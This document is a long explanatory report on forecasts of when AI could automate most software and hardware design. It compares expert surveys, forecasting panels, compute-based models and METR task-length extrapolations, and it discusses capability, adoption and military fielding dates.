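# When AI may automate most software and hardware design: the forecasts, the evidence, and military planning to the mid-2030s

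## What is being forecast, and why the answers differ

Software engineering means deciding what a computer program should do, then writing, checking and maintaining it. Hardware design is the corresponding work for physical products such as chips, circuit boards and aircraft. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, first helped programmers by suggesting short pieces of code. Since 2025 they have also worked as agents. A person sets a goal, and the agent edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until the program passes its tests or the person steps in.

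Several groups of forecasters publish dates by which AI could do most of this work, and the dates run from 2027 to the middle of the century. Armed forces have a stake in the answer because much of the equipment they plan today will only reach its users in the 2030s. Some of the spread is plain disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. A good deal of it, though, comes from forecasters who put dates on different events and use similar words for them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, conclude that definitions explain part of the disagreement and leave a substantial part over: people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates. (Language models drafted most of that review and its human authors checked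 it, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to the exact wording of the surveys it cites.)

### Five milestones, from weakest to strongest

The lowest bar is that AI writes most lines of code. At least one company has cleared it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. (To merge code is to accept it into the shared program.)

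Completing most coding tasks is harder for AI, where a task is a whole job, such as finding and repairing a reported fault. This milestone is meaningful only if it specifies how long the tasks are and how often the system must succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Two months earlier, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had credited a leading model with tasks of nearly five hours, a figure that Sarma and colleagues quote. METR's figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the stricter standard implied by "reliably" probably explains much of the gap. Later models have gone well past five hours at the 50% standard.

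The automated coder is a milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, and the engineers might still contribute a good deal when the milestone arrives, as long as the AI alone would contribute more. A note to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the exact definition. A system qualifies if today's leading AI project, with no human coders and 5% of its computing power given to the AI, would work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. That is a lower bar than "full automation of coding", the phrase in the same document's introduction. The milestone also covers only coding. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, adds what the group calls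 research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, at the level of the best human researcher.

No comparable test exists for when AI does most hardware design. A workable definition is that, for most new products, AI does most of the work of turning a specification into the files a factory builds from. Digital chip design is closest to software because engineers describe chips in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out what the chip does on each clock cycle. Several more stages separate that code from a finished layout, and an aircraft also needs physical tests. Placing hardware above the automated coder is therefore a rough judgement, and AI may well automate chip design before airframe design. AI Futures Project leaves the automation of hardware research out of its model and notes that hardware has longer lead times than software, so the model's automated-coder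 dates are not forecasts for hardware.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the large surveys of AI researchers, sets the highest bar. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including surgery and plumbing as well as programming. A consistent forecaster must therefore expect AI to be capable of software and hardware design no later than HLMI, and possibly decades before. The wording matters a great deal. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar. In one survey that asked about both HLMI and the automation of all occupations, the researchers' median answer was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations.

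### What "80% of the code" leaves out

Anthropic's figure does not establish that AI does 80% of software engineering, as a hypothetical project can show. Suppose a team builds a system that an air force's repair depots use to order spare parts, and the job takes 1,000 working days, including the first year of upkeep.

| Stage | Work in this project | Days | Does a count of merged lines cover it? |
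|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Finding out what the depots need and writing it down | 150 | No |
| Architecture | Dividing the system into parts, choosing the database, planning security | 100 | No |
| Coding | Writing the program | 300 | Yes |
| Testing | Checking the program against the requirements, tracing faults | 200 | Only the test code |
| Deployment | Installing the system, moving the old records, obtaining security approval | 100 | Only the installation scripts |
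| Maintenance | Repairing faults, adapting to new rules and new parts | 150 | Only the code of the repairs |

If AI writes 80% of the lines and, under a generous assumption, saves 80% of the coding time while everything else stays the same, the team saves 240 days out of 1,000. AI has then taken over 24% of the work, and the project goes about 1.3 times as fast. In general, the fraction of total time saved is the share of time spent on coding multiplied by the share of coding that AI takes over.

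The share of time that coding takes is itself uncertain. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), describes software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer. For the size of that layer, it cites a 2019 paper that found coding took developers between 9% and 61% of their time, depending on the study. With those two figures, the same calculation gives a saving of 7% or 49% of the project.

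The true saving could be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. Somebody has to read the AI's code, and if that takes the team 90 extra days, the saving falls from 240 days to 150. But AI systems also already do work in the other stages, which counting lines of code leaves out. Anthropic reports that when an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs, Claude traced the fault in about two hours, while a person would have needed two to three days. The company also estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Both examples come from the company that sells Claude, but they suggest that AI can help with maintenance and testing as well as writing code.

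Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests a modest effect on finished work so far. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. They infer that people remain the bottleneck both before and after the AI writes the code. That seems a fair reading, although counting releases would understate AI's effect if each release now contained more.

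Forecasters disagree about whether the outer layers will stay with humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. They argue that once AI can make a given decision, every competitor can use it to do the same, so the valuable human decisions move up to harder questions, and that teams must still answer for what they deliver. Anthropic agrees that its people still choose the goals and that nobody knows whether today's methods can produce that kind of judgement. But it suspects that judgement may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. The two views are partly compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that society can choose to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers fall. That is a claim about what firms will do with AI, so it could be right even if AI could do the whole job by 2030.

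### Capability, adoption and fielding dates

Every milestone on the ladder therefore has more than one date. The capability date is when some AI system can first do the work, even if only inside one laboratory. The adoption date is when ordinary firms or agencies have AI do most of that work. Military equipment also has a fielding date, when units receive equipment designed that way.

Forecasters who give different dates may hold the same view of the technology, because they may be dating different events. For example, if AI can do most of the design of a military radio in 2030, that year is the capability date. If ordinary contractors then need four years to clear the AI system for secret work, rewrite their procedures and learn where it fails, the adoption date is 2034. A radio whose design starts that year still has to go through prototypes, trials and production, and if those take six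 years, the fielding date is 2040.

The gaps in this example are invented, and adding them up may not give the total delay. An eager contractor might start an AI-led design in 2031 and deliver it in 2037, well ahead of its competitors. New software for a radio already in service might reach units within weeks. For new equipment, budget and procurement cycles account for much of the last gap, and better AI does not automatically shorten those cycles.

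Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct. Past technologies are a poor guide to how long the gap between such dates will be. When American factories took up electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Neither case closely matches an engineering office, because handing over a design process is far harder than signing up for a chatbot but doesn't require rebuilding the premises, as electricity did in factories. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might help with their own deployment, which would shorten the gap.

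### How to read a forecast as a spread

A careful forecaster gives a range of dates with a probability for each part of it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance is 10% and 90%.

Suppose a forecast gives some milestone a 10% chance of being reached before 2028, 40% before 2033, 50% before 2035, 60% before 2038 and 90% before 2060. The median is 2035, and a newspaper would report it as "AI will do this by 2035". Yet the forecast puts a tenth of the probability before 2028 and another tenth on 2060 or later, or never. Only 20% falls from 2033 to 2037, the years most people would call the mid-2030s. A planner who scheduled the milestone for the mid-2030s would therefore have an 80% chance of being wrong, even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

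The forecast is also lopsided, with seven years between the 10th percentile and the median and 25 between the median and the 90th. Real forecasts often have this shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's model, put his 10th percentile for the automated coder at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. He has since revised those dates, but the reason for the long tail of late dates does not depend on them. If the milestone does not arrive while investment is growing fast, it has to arrive when computing power and the number of researchers are growing more slowly, so each further step takes longer. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project gave this as one reason bad news about progress can make a forecast less certain as well as later.

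A forecast's conditions matter as much as its percentiles and are easier to miss. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. The group admits that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had made that assumption while its documentation implied the opposite. Suppose the invented forecast above carries the same condition, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2035. The chance of arrival by then drops from 50% to 35% (0.7 × 50%), and the median moves later. Such a slowdown is a realistic possibility. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic itself wants the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced work. Sarma and colleagues make a similar but milder assumption, that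 investment and technical improvement largely persist, and they do not work out what happens if both stall.

Even without these differences, forecasters disagree. According to the AI Futures Project, two of its members had medians two years apart in April 2026, although they used the same model and the same definition of the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

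The mid-2030s might therefore be the median of a wide forecast, the adoption date for something that becomes possible around 2030, or the capability date of a forecaster who expects slower progress. In the last case, new equipment would follow in the 2040s. Very different kinds of evidence could favour one of these readings over the others, and most of that evidence bears on only one or two of the dates.

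| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and forecasting platforms | Dates and odds from AI researchers and practised forecasters | Mostly capability |
| Length of task | Tests of how long a job AI can complete, and the trend over time | Capability in software |
| A model of coding automation | A calculation of when the automated coder arrives | Capability inside an AI company |
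| AI companies' own records | Code counts, staff surveys and tests on research work | Capability, and adoption inside those companies |
| Working software teams | Measurements of speed and output with AI | Adoption in software |
| Processor design by AI agents | Engineering experiments on chips | Capability in hardware |
| A digitally designed trainer aircraft | The programme's record from design to delivery | Fielding |
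| Military planning | Lead times of decisions that officials face now | Which choices depend on the date |

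## What surveys and forecasting platforms say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016, with nearly identical questions each time. The third round, in October 2023, produced the dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, it wrote to about 20,000 people for that round, everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. To avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions, it paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. About 15% of those invited took part.

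AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for all occupations |
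|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The dates in the first row come from the waits of 45 and 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Published accounts of the 2022 round differ by a year. The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. A 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences as the 2016 round, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found no significant difference. After those six years, the date moved 12 or 13 years earlier over the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier over the next fourteen months.

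### From many answers to one date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two forms of the question. Some respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by each of three given years, and others estimated the years by which it would reach three given probabilities. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves, so the result for 2040, for example, is the mean of everyone's probability for 2040. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

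This date may not match what most respondents believe. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. AI Impacts pointed out in its summary of the 2023 results that real respondents disagree at least this much.

The sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others, so the published date is somewhat too late. The under-representation of company researchers probably has the same effect. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible bias in the other direction, because people who choose to work on AI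 may be optimistic about how far it can go.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, gives some idea of how differently company staff might answer. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Each group was judging its own work, so a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse could agree about the technology and still give different answers. Anthropic's staff see new models first, but they also work for a company that profits from high expectations.

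Age is a further weakness of the 2042 date. The respondents gave their answers in December 2024, before coding agents came into general use.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The occupations question applies HLMI's standard to whole jobs. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 round counted an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent. Yet in the 2024 round, the date for occupations was 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

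Both definitions concern what machines can do, and neither requires an employer to have used them. The wording therefore does not support the suggestion by Sarma and colleagues that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which would explain the gap as the time between capability and adoption. Some respondents may still have had adoption in mind. Others may have taken "task" to mean something one could set a machine as a test, while "occupation" made them think of judges, priests and nurses, whose work seems hard to hand over entirely to a machine. Both explanations are guesses. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think that the different definitions and question formats may contribute. Differences in who answered are unlikely to explain it, because AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random.

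AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers on tasks with those on occupations and finds a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On the tasks question alone, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. The chance for almost the same year is therefore one half or one fifth, depending on whether the analyst uses the tasks question alone or combines it with the occupations question, even though the two questions should have the same answer. A survey this sensitive to the method of analysis cannot settle whether a milestone belongs in the 2030s or the 2050s. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in the *FAQ* that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

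The movement between rounds is better evidence than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly constant and both dates have come forward since 2022. But repeated revisions in one direction are also a problem, because forecasters who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. If the HLMI date had kept moving at the pace of the last interval, it would now be about 2034. This extrapolates from a single interval and can't replace a new survey, but it shows how much could have changed since December 2024. Sarma and colleagues also cite an older finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the forecast. The last two rounds, at 24 and 18 years, both fall in that range.

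### The coding milestones

AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements, and these are closer to the subject of software design. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives at least a 50% chance by 2028 that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch without help. It gives the same chance for an AI system that downloads a language model and fine-tunes it on its own. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further for a particular purpose.)

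Both milestones have probably become feasible ahead of that date. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take skilled people about three hours, and a simple version of either milestone would plausibly take about that long. This is a judgement, because AI Impacts describes each milestone only briefly and appoints nobody to decide whether it has been met. A demonstration site that takes test payments may count, but a site that a bank would trust with customers' money also needs security reviews and somebody to answer for failures, which belong to the outer layers of software engineering.

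The same population may have been wrong by decades about mathematics. In 2023 it gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this date had moved to about 2054 by the 2024 round. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result, which could take years, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Between the two survey rounds, researchers moved their date for HLMI five years earlier but their date for this mathematics task, one of HLMI's components, about four years later, so they evidently do not work out the HLMI date from the dates for its component tasks.

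### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions about world events. Its results for 20 April to 11 May 2026 are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

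- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

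These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives the experts' overall chance of AGI as about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians across a group do not multiply exactly. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes the forecast sound earlier and firmer than it is. The experts were also predicting when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after it is built.

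For software and hardware design, the word "every" matters most, because a single occupation that resists automation, such as psychotherapy or courtroom advocacy, would delay the AGI date even if AI had been doing most engineering for years. The panel expects much faster progress on coding alone. The median expert expects a model that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. The experts' date is about twenty years before their date for AGI. Doing most software engineering is harder than completing eight-hour tasks but easier than reaching AGI, and the panel's answers are compatible with almost any date in between.

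### Where a date in the 2030s comes from

The researchers and the panel both put their central dates outside the mid-2030s. Sarma and colleagues say that central estimates in the 2030s come instead from prediction platforms and models based on computing power.

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts and scores them for accuracy. Its median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, although a footnote in the same review implies a date nearer 2030. The stricter of Metaculus's two versions of the question requires a single system to pass as human in a long conversation with sceptical judges, answer exam questions, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and assemble a model car with a robot.

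Such criteria let an administrator decide whether the event has happened, which the AI Impacts questions do not. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms have to choose narrow targets, which are easier to reach, and that this makes their dates earlier than those in surveys. For software engineering, the dates could be too early or too late. AI can solve interview problems long before it can maintain a large program, but the robot requirement could delay the question's resolution until well after AI has taken over most coding. Metaculus users have a strong record on short-term questions, but nobody yet knows whether that skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

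Other forecasts are calculated from trends in computing power. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* of 2020. It estimates the brain's computing capacity, uses that to judge how much computation a human-level system would need, and projects when developers will have it. Higher spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms all bring the date closer. In simplified form, if the requirement is R times what a project can use today, and usable computation grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is log R ÷ log g.

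As an illustration, assume that R, the factor by which usable computation must grow from its 2026 level, is 1,000. If usable computation triples every year, this takes 6.3 years, giving a date of 2032. If it only doubles every year, it takes 10 years, giving 2036. But nobody knows R well. If the comparison with the brain understates the requirement by another factor of 1,000, both waits double, and the dates become 2039 and 2046. A modest change in the inputs moves the date across the whole range in dispute.

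That is roughly what happened to Cotra's forecast, which had a median of about 2050 when she made it in 2020. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with updated trends give central dates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the last stretch might take a few years instead of decades.

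Some of these forecasters have since moved much further toward shorter timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. In April, his median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028. The article places such views at the alarmed end of a small community, and Cotra has called for far more and better evidence.

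*My AI Opinions*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. Its central argument is that the length of task AI can complete has been growing exponentially and, if that continued, would reach human level near the early end of that range. The later dates allow for a technical obstacle, a shortage of computing power around 2028, or a mistake in the whole argument.

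The post also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of that point. Adding the two medians gives an adoption date of about 2044, though medians do not add exactly. So even a forecaster who gives 2034 as the capability date would not expect ordinary design offices to have switched to AI by then.

In policy work, 2035 can be a chosen horizon rather than a predicted date. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports what foreign-policy experts expected of AI in 2035. The organisers chose that year, and the experts considered the most advanced capabilities by then highly uncertain. Bengio and colleagues, writing for an international audience of governments, look no further than 2030. Neither source forecasts that AI will do most software or hardware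 design by the mid-2030s. When a planning paper mentions 2035, it is worth checking whether the year is a prediction or only the end of the planning period.

The date in the 2030s is therefore a central estimate of when general AI will arrive, under definitions that each source chose for its own purposes. None of these forecasters based it on the work of designing hardware.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

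Nobody can yet check the accuracy of AGI forecasts, but Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, has compared some shorter-term forecasts with what happened. The table includes two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematical problems with known answers.

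| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
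| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming result is the most striking for this report. More than a year before the deadline, AI had scored over twice what an unusually optimistic panel member had predicted. Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, when steady progress tends to multiply them. If progress multiplies scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and a low score can become a high one quickly.

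Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would take six months took between six and 18. Sarma and colleagues note that some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. These are some of the earliest forecasts, and they are harder to dismiss because company leaders have the best recent record of these groups. However, the leaders have a financial interest in their forecasts, and the record covers only 18 months.

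Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that an expert panel that reviews the field every five years reached a similar conclusion, that few people in 2021 had predicted where AI would be today. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have so far adjusted their forecasts slightly in response. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 rose 0.2 points on a ten-point scale among experts and 0.4 points among superforecasters.

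These misses suggest that the long-range dates may also be too late, but not by how much. If the experts overestimate the remaining wait by a factor of two, their 2050 becomes 2038. The evidence for such a correction is also one-sided. Todd had argued for early AGI before he scored these forecasts, and companies can train their models for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. Engineers often work with unclear requirements and ageing programs, which have no set answers to train on. Sarma and colleagues add that superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about AI risk after months of structured debate, so skill at short-range forecasting may not resolve long-range questions.

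Forecasters were much more accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in national output or employment by now, and none has appeared. AI use at work grew faster than they predicted but stayed within Todd's range. This record is a good reason to move capability dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to move adoption dates earlier by the same number of years.

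## Extrapolating the length of task that AI can complete

The 3.1 hours in Todd's table is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the working time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI runs. METR, which produced the figure, has measured horizons for models going back to 2019, and they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line gives a projected date for when AI could complete a longer task. AI Futures Project uses the same measure in its forecast of the automated coder.

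### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering and AI research, all of which a program can score. In one of the shortest, people take three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script. They take nine minutes to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

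METR then timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow worker. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the length instead.

Each model tries each task about eight times, and a run counts as a success if it reaches roughly the standard of the human attempts. METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

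p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's record. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks and 36% of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizons of actual models were between four and six times their 80% horizons.

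The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's horizon together.

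### The series since GPT-4

Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizons for GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the earlier value for Claude Opus 4.6, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
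| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (14.5 before METR's correction of March 2026) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on which years the trend is fitted to. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The March correction lowered the values for recent models, so 89 days is probably somewhat too short. Four months is a common round figure for the recent doubling time.

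METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### From three hours to a work-year

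If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

years to target = doubling time in years × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

Mythos Preview is a convenient starting point because its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes lies well inside the range that METR's tasks covered. Starting from a newer model would change the projected date only if that model were above or below the trend. If the target is a 2,000-hour job, about a year's work for one person, the horizon must grow to 645 times its current length, which takes about 9.3 doublings.

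If task length doubles every four months, the wait from March 2026 is 3.1 years, until spring 2029. If it doubles every 207 days, the wait is 5.3 years, until mid-2031. For the date to fall in mid-2035, each doubling would have to take about a year, which is nearly twice the long-run average and about three times the recent figure.

Nobody has shown that an AI system with a horizon of one work-year could do most software engineering, and other targets are just as defensible. The next table applies the formula to four of them, all at an 80% success rate.

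| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 207 days | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | early 2028 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 | mid-2035 |
| Ten work-years | 12.7 | mid-2030 | spring 2033 | late 2038 |
| A hundred work-years | 16.0 | mid-2031 | spring 2035 | early 2042 |

A hundred work-years is a project for 50 engineers over two years, which is not unusual for military software. If the long-run trend continues, AI would be able to complete a project of that size in 2035. A forecaster can therefore predict a date in the mid-2030s either by expecting progress to slow or by setting a much harder target.

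Requiring a higher success rate also makes the forecast dates later. With a β of 0.86, a model's 95% horizon is about a sixth of its 80% horizon, so requiring 95% success instead of 80% adds 2.6 doublings, which take ten months at the recent pace and a year and a half at the long-run pace. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure 95% horizons with confidence, so this estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

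### How much the measurement errors matter

METR's figures for how long each task takes a human are one source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating these figures as uncertain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

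Because the formula uses the logarithm of the horizon, a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) moves the work-year date by only about five months at the recent pace and eight months at the long-run pace. The doubling time affects the date more, but it changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for the easy tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows.

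The choice of people METR timed makes a larger difference. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample was very small and drawn from METR's own peers. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the AI's success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. An AI system with a three-hour horizon may therefore manage only tasks that would take a maintainer 10 to 40 minutes. If the target is a year of work by people who know the program well, the forecast date is 9 to 17 months later at the recent pace, or 1.3 to 2.4 years later at the long-run pace.

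METR has had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. The January version of its task set had 31 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Because long tasks are scarce, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours with that task set as unreliable.

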